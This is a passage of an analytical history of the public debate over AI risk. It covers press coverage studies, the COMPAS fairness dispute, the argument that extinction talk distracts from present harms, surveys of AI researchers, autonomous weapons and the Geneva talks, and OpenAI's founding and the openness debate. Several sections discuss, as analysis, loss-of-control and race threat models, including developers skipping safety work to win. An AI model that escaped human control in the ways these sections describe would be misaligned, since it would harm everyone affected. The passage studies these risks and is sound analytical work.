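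Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks even well-qualified commentators forget this when they discuss AI. An engineer who says a plane's wing will probably stay on hasn't shown that the plane is safe to fly. This principle doesn't support any particular estimate of the danger from AI, but it means experts who wanted the public to stop worrying had to show more than that a catastrophe was unlikely.

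The sociologist Vassilis Galanos has made the most sustained criticism of the famous people who warned about AI. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) calls them "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field whose authority spreads to another. It follows their press statements from 2014 to 2018, traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) names Hawking, Musk, Gates and Tegmark, and describes an "impressive lack of voices" from people who build AI.

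AI researchers argued publicly on both sides. Russell co-wrote the article that began the public argument in 2014 and spent the next few years defending his position in print. DeepMind's three founders went to the Puerto Rico meeting, and one of them, Shane Legg, had already said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for this century. Ng, Etzioni and LeCun argued on the other side. Still, an ordinary reader was much more likely to recognise Hawking's name than any of theirs.

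Two Oxford studies show more clearly who got into the papers. The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarises an analysis of eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, a large share for one person, though some may have mentioned him only because of his cars. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics.

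The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain, and the same number in the United States, up to September 2019. Ten people in each country accounted for at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the specialists had none. The 16% with links to industry received about 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. Journalists kept returning to the same few experts, most of whom had ties to companies that sold AI. One technology reporter explained that once you find somebody who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them".

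Having more AI experts in the debate might not have made it more sober. Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype harmed their research, but many admitted that they had to exaggerate a little to win funding.

The effect on policy was also limited. A draft report to the European Parliament in May 2016 suggested that AI might one day threaten "the survival of the species". Parliament dropped those words from the resolution it passed the following February and kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. In October 2016, a White House report concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy.

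### Luddites and Terminators

In January 2016, after an online vote, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse, and singled out Musk and Hawking. The award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, is for the worst attempt to hold back innovation. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that such warnings would discourage the public and lawmakers from supporting AI research.

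The Luddite label fitted badly, because Musk had paid for AI research the year before and announced OpenAI a month earlier, and the open letter that he and Hawking signed called for more research. Russell later remarked that a definition of Luddite that included Alan Turing and Bill Gates was odd. Atkinson's underlying worry was more reasonable, because frightening publicity can damage a field. Karnofsky shared that concern while funding work on the danger.

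Tegmark wrote that many researchers on both sides rolled their eyes at headlines in which Hawking warned about the rise of the robots, usually above a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon. He joked that such articles summed up the scenario his colleagues did *not* worry about. The pictures suggested metal bodies and malice, but Russell's argument requires neither.

He was right about the pictures. Silicon UK illustrated Gates's remarks with a robot chasing people and the caption "Crush, kill, destroy". TechRadar used a picture of Asimo, Honda's friendly walking robot, and warned readers that it was "going to get you". Audioboom's *Could Artificial Intelligence signal the end of the human race?* (2014) introduced Hawking's interview with a reference to *Terminator*.

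The films were hard to avoid, however, because they gave people something to picture. Musk himself had mentioned *Terminator* when discussing AI on television in June 2014. Even the teaching guide by Burton and colleagues includes a case study on Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in those films.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz found that killer robots did not dominate coverage of AI in the *New York Times* in these years. They collected more than 3 million articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and picked out every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was on five-point scales, and ticked boxes for particular hopes and fears, such as better healthcare or loss of control.

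Over the thirty years, the paper published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. Both kinds became much more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level, and fears about jobs also rose sharply. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely linked to AI between 2010 and 2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "empathy".

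The tripling is less certain than it sounds, because it is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers ticked the box. They tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI.

| Workers who had to tick the box | Labels that were correct | Genuine cases found |
|---|---|---|
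| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The 100% in the first row may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz looked for genuine cases only among paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. The rule can also produce too many false mentions of a rare subject. If each worker wrongly ticked "loss of control" in one paragraph out of a hundred, 8,000 paragraphs would produce about 240 false mentions, more than the 231 mentions they found. Nobody knows how many of the 231 were mistakes. But mistakes spread evenly over the years would make a rise look smaller, so the upward trend is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

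The meaning of the trend is less clear. The instructions gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples of loss of control, so a film review could count as a mention. The count also gave an optimistic article about a slightly better phone assistant the same weight as a pessimistic one warning of human extinction. Fast and Horvitz thought the rise suggested that more of the public believed dangerous AI might soon be possible, which is a lot to infer from a single newspaper. However, they also used a program trained on their labels to check five years of Reddit posts, and found a similar rise.

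Fast and Horvitz found that optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout, but *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) misreports their result as a change from largely optimistic coverage to a more critical tone.

### Whether the pattern lasted

Most later research agrees with them about the overall tone. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a study of several news organisations that found mostly positive coverage from 1956 to 2018, and another that found coverage in four British and American outlets growing more critical. The Oxford researchers who counted Musk's appearances found that nearly 60% of the British articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. Journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best answer to the problem it was supposed to solve.

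The tone changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles published in the six months before and the six months after the release, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. Their software identified the situation each sentence described and the role of each participant. In "artists warn against AI images", for example, it would identify a warning, with artists as the speakers and AI images as the topic. This let them search for danger without relying on a list of gloomy words. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences and judged what AI was doing in them.

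| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences with AI as the source of danger (first reader, second reader) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
| Danger-related sentences with a vague or unspecified threat from AI (first reader, second reader) | 13%, 16% | 28%, 30.5% |

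The most dramatic figures describe only sentences that already mentioned some danger. Before ChatGPT, those sentences often presented AI as the solution or balanced its risks and benefits. Afterwards, they usually presented it as the threat. The share of all articles in the collection with any danger-related language rose by only about seven percentage points. Much of the new worry was about fraud, abuse and cheating in exams rather than losing control of a superintelligence. The study leaves out the *New York Times*, which charges its readers, so its figures can't simply extend Fast and Horvitz's graph.

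The change wasn't universal either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 study of Chinese state-aligned media that found pride and optimism about AI and almost no mention of risk. In countries where the press did report the danger, most people still worried more about losing their jobs than about human extinction, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024).

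## Present harms, weapons and distant catastrophe

While Musk and Hawking were warning about machines that nobody had built, judges, lenders and police forces were already using software to make decisions about people. By 2016 some researchers thought the warnings drew attention away from that software and so made its problems harder to fix. If they were right, the claim that AI could be the most important conversation of our time could do harm even if the danger from superintelligence was real.

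### Near-term and long-term risks

Near-term risks are harms from AI systems that already exist or soon will, such as a program that unfairly rejects loan applicants. Long-term risks are dangers from future systems at or above human level. The labels describe when a harm might happen, but people often use them to mean how bad it would be. A chatbot that helped a terrorist make a virus would be a near-term risk, even though the virus could kill millions.

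Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that people on both sides of the later debate confused different kinds of risk. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and thinks people talk too much about doomsday, used "existential threats" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who fears a catastrophe, did much the same with "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential".

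A risk can also stop being long-term sooner than expected. In 2016 most AI researchers thought machines were decades away from taking over AI research, but ten years later machines do a good deal of it.

Simple programs can also fail in much the way that Russell worried more advanced machines would. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, an article in *Nature* in October 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo describe a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the records rarely listed them as having needed further care. As a result, the program predicted the records accurately without identifying all the patients in danger, which was what the doctors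 wanted.

### ProPublica and COMPAS

*Machine Bias*, published in May 2016 by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, was the best-known evidence of present harm. It investigated COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe sold the program to courts and prisons across the United States. COMPAS based its scores on 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents had ever gone to prison, and none of them asked about race.

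The scores could lead judges to give longer sentences. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and his lawyer accepted the prosecutor's offer of a year in the county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. After the program's creator testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing, the judge cut the sentence to eighteen months. He said he would probably have given Zilly eighteen months if he hadn't seen the score.

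ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk. The table uses the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
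| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as similar white defendants to have been rated higher risk. ProPublica concluded that the scoring program was biased against black people.

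Northpointe rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, citing figures like those in the last row. A higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both races, so a judge could read it the same way whatever the defendant's race.

Both sides' figures were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that an imperfect program can't satisfy both tests of fairness when one group reoffends more often than the other. In an invented example, a program rates two groups of 100 defendants. In each group, it rates 60% of the people who will reoffend as high-risk, and 60% of its high-risk ratings are right.

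| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high risk and don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

The program works equally well for both groups by Northpointe's measure, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a bad rating. Chouldechova's general formula is:

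FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The share of a group that reoffends is p. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it does not rate high risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must also differ.

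In Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had been as precise for black defendants as it was for white ones, and had missed the same share of reoffenders, its false positive rate for black defendants would have been 38%, according to the formula. The actual rate was 45%, against 23% for white defendants, so the different rates of reoffending account for roughly two-thirds of the gap.

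That doesn't show the program is fair, because ProPublica and Northpointe could count only arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the 51% partly measures policing, and COMPAS passes the unfairness on to the courts.

ProPublica replied to Northpointe that the program looked very different to a defendant than to a judge, which is a fair description of the disagreement. In one place, though, ProPublica carelessly wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of black defendants rated higher risk. The correct figure for that group is 37%, while 45% is the share of black defendants who didn't reoffend but had been rated higher risk. This second figure, the false positive rate, also has a weakness as a measure of fairness, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using it as one. If the police began arresting many people from one group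 who posed almost no risk, that group's false positive rate would fall, even though the program still rated everyone as it had before.

Programming could not have settled this dispute, because someone has to decide which kind of mistake matters more. The dispute arose with a questionnaire rather than a superintelligence, but in Russell's terms it is still a problem of value alignment.

### Crawford, jobs and the Stanford report

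Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft Research, cited ProPublica's findings a month later in a New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and prompted many conferences, and that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from discrimination by existing systems. The loudest voices in the debate, she wrote, were affluent white men. She said that the biggest threat to them was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", but that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

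She was right about who was speaking. Hawking, Musk, Gates, Bostrom and Tegmark were unlikely ever to have a judge consult their COMPAS scores, and people tend to notice the dangers that could affect them. But this doesn't show that the danger they described was imaginary, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill the people who had already suffered discrimination.

Her point about money was weaker. Musk's grants were tiny compared with what companies were spending to make AI more capable, and some of the grants went to problems she cared about, such as getting AI systems to explain their decisions.

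Crawford then joined Calo, a law professor, in proposing that researchers instead study how a system affects everyone it touches, from its design to its regulation. They gave the example of Chicago, where the police used a program to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that people on the list became more likely to attract police attention, but shootings didn't fall. Crawford and Calo quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". They noted that hospitals and courts were already using AI, though there was no agreed way to measure its effects on people.

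Job losses were the other main near-term worry, and Andrew Ng thought policymakers should focus on them instead of killer AI. Unlike the harms ProPublica reported, most of these losses hadn't happened. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016 a study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, examined the separate tasks within each job and put the figure at 9%. Accepting the 47% estimate while dismissing superintelligence as speculation was inconsistent, because both were predictions.

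The fullest official-looking response to the alarm came from Stanford University in September 2016. It was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project that Eric Horvitz conceived and endowed to issue reports at intervals for a century. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) considered how AI might change transport, health care, education and other parts of life in a typical North American city by 2030. GeekWire's summary was that people could forget their Terminator nightmares for at least fifteen years, and that AI would make life easier for many people but some would lose their jobs.

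Reporters picked out the Stanford panel's statement that there was no cause for concern that AI posed "an imminent threat to humanity", which Digital Trends quoted in *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us*. Few people who feared superintelligence had said it was imminent. Bostrom's own poll put even odds of human-level machines at 2040 or later, outside the period that the panel studied. The panel included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, two of the best-known sceptics. Its reassurance was reasonable for 2016, but it didn't extend to 2050, and with AI now speeding up AI research, even the years to 2030 look less certain than they did.

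### The distraction argument

Crawford's complaint has become one of the most common objections to talk of existential risk. It has three premises:

1. The public, the press and lawmakers can give AI only a limited amount of attention.
2. Talk of extinction takes up attention that present harms would otherwise get.
3. When present harms get less attention, fewer people work to correct them, and the victims lose.

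Someone could accept all three and still think the danger of extinction is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. In 2015 Bostrom feared the opposite problem, that interest in privacy and driverless cars would crowd out concern about superintelligence.

Attention to AI as a whole isn't fixed, since Ryazanov and colleagues found far more articles about it after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the British coverage that the Oxford researchers examined was about products and other industry news, so a story about COMPAS competed for space more with product launches than with Bostrom's warnings about extinction.

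The premise is more convincing for a single budget, where a dollar given to one cause can't go to another. When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, Holden Karnofsky also considered lost jobs and ranked them lower. But the foundation funded work on pandemics and farm animals too, so it's far from clear that money withheld from AI safety research would have gone to the victims of biased software.

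### Two tests of the argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

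Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who had read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

People who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms didn't reliably fall, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

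One result did look like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four of that many tests will usually look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is small enough to be chance.

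This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It's weaker evidence about attention, because participants spent a few minutes on five headlines and could rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas an editor has one front page and a parliament has a limited number of days. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, so either they didn't take extinction very seriously or a ten-point scale was too narrow to show the difference.

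Other research suggests that extinction draws less public attention than more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long, and that public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

Swoboda and colleagues examined what politicians and companies did. They used critics' writing in the press to reconstruct the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Their version relies on four alleged effects of such talk rather than on people's limited attention: it is said to create hype and attract investment, let technology executives dominate policy while arguing for self-regulation, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether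 extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

They found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of doomsday. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, and tobacco companies did so by playing down the risks of their products. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

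California is a good counterexample, but it is only one state. Swoboda and colleagues mostly counted a lack of evidence that extinction talk had an effect against the argument, although hardly anyone had looked for such evidence. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The researchers conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, a company that spends its time removing offensive and biased material from its training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

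The distraction argument therefore fails as a general rule. It may still hold for a particular grant or law, but a critic making that case has to show what the money or time would otherwise have gone to.

### What worries AI researchers most

A different kind of evidence for Crawford's view came in March 2026. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, explains that she and her colleagues read the answers and sorted them by hand. These are some of the categories for the 3,718 answers:

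| Chief worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of human agency | 1.0% |

Karanam calls the results a "clear corrective to the media hype" about extinction. The results do show that few researchers put extinction first, but no concern came close to a majority. Bias, which Crawford thought the debate was neglecting, scored only about one percentage point higher than existential risk. Researchers who worried that nobody could control advanced AI were counted under "alignment and control", although loss of control is the usual explanation of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Adding that category and the loss of human agency to existential risk could bring the total as high as 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation.

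The share of researchers who name a danger as their chief worry also doesn't show how likely they think it is. Imagine 100 researchers who all think AI is 90% likely to spread harmful misinformation and 5% likely to cause human extinction. If each names misinformation as the chief worry, a survey will find that 0% put extinction first. So the 3% doesn't conflict with the 2023 survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. A person may also worry most about a danger they consider very unlikely.

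Worry doesn't even follow severity closely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for the next few years. The category of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24, but twentieth when experts on each risk rated its severity.

The priority claim is about what should come first, though, so asking researchers what worries them most is in one way more relevant to it than asking them about probability. Most AI researchers evidently don't rank extinction first even among the dangers of AI. That fits the 2016 survey, in which few of them thought Russell's problem was the most valuable one to work on.

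### Autonomous weapons

People who feared superintelligence and people who thought it was a fantasy could campaign together against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Such weapons needed no breakthrough, so Crawford's objection to science fiction didn't apply. They also mattered to anyone who feared losing control of AI, since a hostile machine would be more dangerous in a world full of weapons that no person had to fire. Stone and colleagues on the Stanford panel said little about these weapons because they had decided to write about cities and leave out military uses.

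The two groups had already made contact. Human rights organisations had been running the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots since 2013. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* reports that Heather Roff gave a talk on autonomous weapons at the Puerto Rico meeting, and that the campaign welcomed the open letter that followed because its research questions included such weapons.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a separate open letter on autonomous weapons, which Russell presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists Hawking, Musk, the DeepMind team, Noam Chomsky and Yann LeCun among the signatories, although LeCun thought fears of a machine takeover were overblown. The newsletter also mentions a letter by economists and business leaders about AI's effect on the economy, which the Puerto Rico meeting had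 also inspired. In these two cases, a meeting about distant dangers led directly to campaigns about nearer ones rather than distracting from them.

The weapons letter argued that autonomous weapons were years away, not decades, and that if any major military power pressed ahead, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need rare materials or enormous factories, so every large army could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would soon reach the black market. The letter predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", suited to assassination, terrorising a population and killing members of one ethnic group. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

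The best-known objection came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. In January 2015 the AAAI had scheduled a debate between him and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch. Arkin thought robots might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He argued that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, and shoot early because they want to live. A robot has none of these motives, and its owners can let it hold fire until the target is confirmed. He favoured a moratorium until robots could meet that standard, but not a permanent ban.

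Arkin's hope depends on machines that can tell a fighter from a farmer with a spade and recognize when someone is surrendering, which no machine could do reliably in 2015. It also concerns how a careful army would use the weapons, whereas the letter was about what would happen once everyone had them. Both could be right. Suppose robots kill half as many civilians in each battle as soldiers would, but governments fight three times as many battles because fewer of their own troops are at risk. Civilian deaths would then rise by half. The letter itself raised the possibility that machines would save soldiers' lives but make it easier to go to war.

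In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. An executive shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive. The drone flies at a dummy and blows a hole in the dummy's forehead. Unknown attackers later use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. Russell then appears as himself and says the film shows what would result from combining and miniaturising existing technologies. Campaigners showed the film at a UN meeting in Geneva the same month.

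The film was a great improvement on the Terminator pictures newspapers had been printing, because the danger it showed required no malice or superintelligence in the machine. Its weapons were close to the cheap killer drones Jaron Lanier had imagined in 2014. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies these weapons, objected that governments had no plans to mass-produce drones for killing civilians and that defenders would find countermeasures. His point about defences was fair. But the letter had predicted an arms race, not a plan to kill civilians, and drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine. Both sides have used some that can steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack when jamming cuts the radio link. A person usually still picks the target, so it's debatable how many count as autonomous weapons.

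### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member countries. They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, more than 100 countries wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

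The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Russia objected, and early on 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference accepted a weaker decision. It asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" a set of rules by 2028 and left open whether they would be legally binding.

News reports differed on the outcome of the talks. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) describes an agreement, while *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks ended without a mandate for a treaty. Ziegler's title, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), comes closest to describing the result. Governments agreed for the first time under the convention to draft rules on these weapons, but the countries that objected to a binding treaty can also object to every sentence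 of the draft.

The 2015 letter called for a ban, and eleven years later there isn't one. Some of the countries with the most to gain from the weapons didn't want binding rules, and under the convention they didn't have to accept any. Lack of attention is a poor explanation, because Hawking, Musk, human rights groups and most of the world's governments supported the cause, and a film promoting it was widely watched.

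## Research, openness or regulation

Most governments in Geneva wanted binding rules on one kind of weapon, but people who thought the future of AI mattered more than almost anything else had no common demand. Some wanted well-meaning people to build advanced AI first and share it. Others wanted governments to watch and wait, researchers to agree on principles, or lawmakers to step in before anything went wrong. These positions depended on different guesses about how much time was left and on trust in different people, but one person could support several of them. Elon Musk, who had already paid for research grants, supported three of the four between December 2015 and July 2017.

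### Why OpenAI began

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If somebody was going to build it anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

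Altman's email is public because Musk later sued OpenAI. The court case and OpenAI's own blog posts made dozens of messages from 2015 to 2018 public. Both sides had reasons to pick messages that helped them, and some passages are redacted, but the emails show what the founders told one another in private.

In June Altman promised that safety would be "a first-class requirement". He also mentioned a letter about regulation, which he wanted to hold back until the laboratory was running. He saw no conflict between building AI and regulating it.

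OpenAI (2015) announced its launch on 11 December. The founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might arrive. They thought that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. As a non-profit, OpenAI would have no shareholders to satisfy. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

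OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion. Musk had proposed that figure about three weeks earlier. He said $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He eventually gave $38 million, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million from all donors combined.

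OpenAI's announcement exists in two versions. In the version on its website, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the press release, which Conn (2015) reproduced on the day of the launch in *OpenAI Announced*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". The word "safely" matters because critics soon argued that OpenAI might have to choose between distributing AI broadly and keeping it safe.

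Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that they thought many AIs would be safer than a few. Levy asked whether sharing everything would help a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to restrain a few bad actors in the same way. His argument holds only if defending against a powerful AI is roughly as easy as attacking with one.

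### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), six days after OpenAI's launch. He thought the worry about Dr. Evil was misplaced, because anyone who could control a superintelligence at all would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who cares about nothing but finishing first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. Dr. Good can win only with a long lead, which he would lose by publishing his work.

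Alexander conceded that sharing AI would make sense if it improved slowly and people could easily control it. But he argued that if AI went from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond ours in a month, a balance between many AIs would have no time to develop. He compared sharing AI openly to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb from car parts, when a slight mistake in assembly would blow up half the world.

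He was too relaxed about the danger OpenAI wanted to prevent. He thought a world ruled by Google would be worse than constitutional government, but not nearly as bad as extinction. That is true, but it doesn't show that extinction was more likely than rule by Google.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) thought that publishing more would probably do good in the near term, but he worried about the last stage of a race to superintelligence. Suppose a system needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a week's lead will lose to someone less careful. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

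More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will be reckless. As an illustration, if each close rival independently has a one in ten chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom also responded to Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. If everyone builds on the same published code, all the AIs may have the same flaw. Even if they don't, nothing guarantees that they will act in people's interests. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet.

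But Bostrom agreed with OpenAI that openness made it less likely that a small group would control the future. In the journal version of his paper, published in May 2017, he recommended partial openness, so that outsiders could help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. That would keep some of the benefit of openness without giving unscrupulous developers the AI's design.

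Others defended openness more strongly. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted overwhelming public opposition to large, secret AI projects. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI safety researchers disagreed among themselves. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create general AI in a few hands.

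The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that however dangerous DeepMind was on its own, a credible competitor would make it more dangerous by giving it a reason to hurry. This objection would hold even if OpenAI published nothing.

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders almost at once. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email whose sender recommended the essay and called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within an hour that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" to the email, in which Sutskever also said that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

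Sutskever's position was sensible, and close to Bostrom's. But a few weeks earlier Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When a *Wired* fact-checker asked about this in March, another founder, Greg Brockman, drafted a more careful answer, saying that sharing a dangerous technology immediately might be a mistake.

### Ideas or computers

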